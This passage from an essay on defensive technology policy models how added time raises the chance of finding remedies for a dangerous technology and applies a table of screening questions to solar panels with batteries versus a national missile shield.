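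Both men think that more time would help. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes a simple model in which a dangerous technology can become safe at some rate as people find remedies, and that rate may fall as the technology spreads. If the rate is 20 percent a year, the chance of having a remedy is 33 percent after two years and 63 percent after five. If the technology spreads everywhere after two years and the rate then drops to 5 percent, the chance after five years is only 42 percent. Buterin's pause on hardware would provide some of that extra time, so his program needs to slow some development as well as speed up defense.

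### Choosing what to build

The objections suggest questions to ask before funding a technology. The table applies these questions to solar panels with batteries, which Buterin favors, and to a nationwide missile shield.

| Question | Solar panels with batteries | National missile shield |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make attacking others safer for its owner? | Hardly | Yes, by weakening retaliation |
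| Would people be safer if their rivals had it too? | Yes | Probably not |
| Can many people run it independently? | Yes | No, it needs a central command |
| Is it useful when nobody attacks? | Yes, every sunny day | No |
| Can it be ready before the threat changes? | Often within months | Rivals can add warheads while it is under construction |

Solar power passes, with some conditions. Chinese companies make more than 80 percent of the world's panels, so a country that waits for a crisis to order them may not get any. Many systems also connect to the internet, and a hacker or manufacturer might be able to switch off thousands at once. A battery that works offline avoids that danger.

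Hospitals in Ukraine have used solar panels and batteries to keep working when Russian missiles cut off the electricity, so each missile does less harm but costs Russia just as much. The missile shield does badly by nearly every measure, though a small system against a few missiles or short-range rockets would do much better. If a country already faces a large nuclear arsenal, a treaty limiting both sides' missiles would probably protect it better than a shield, for far less money.
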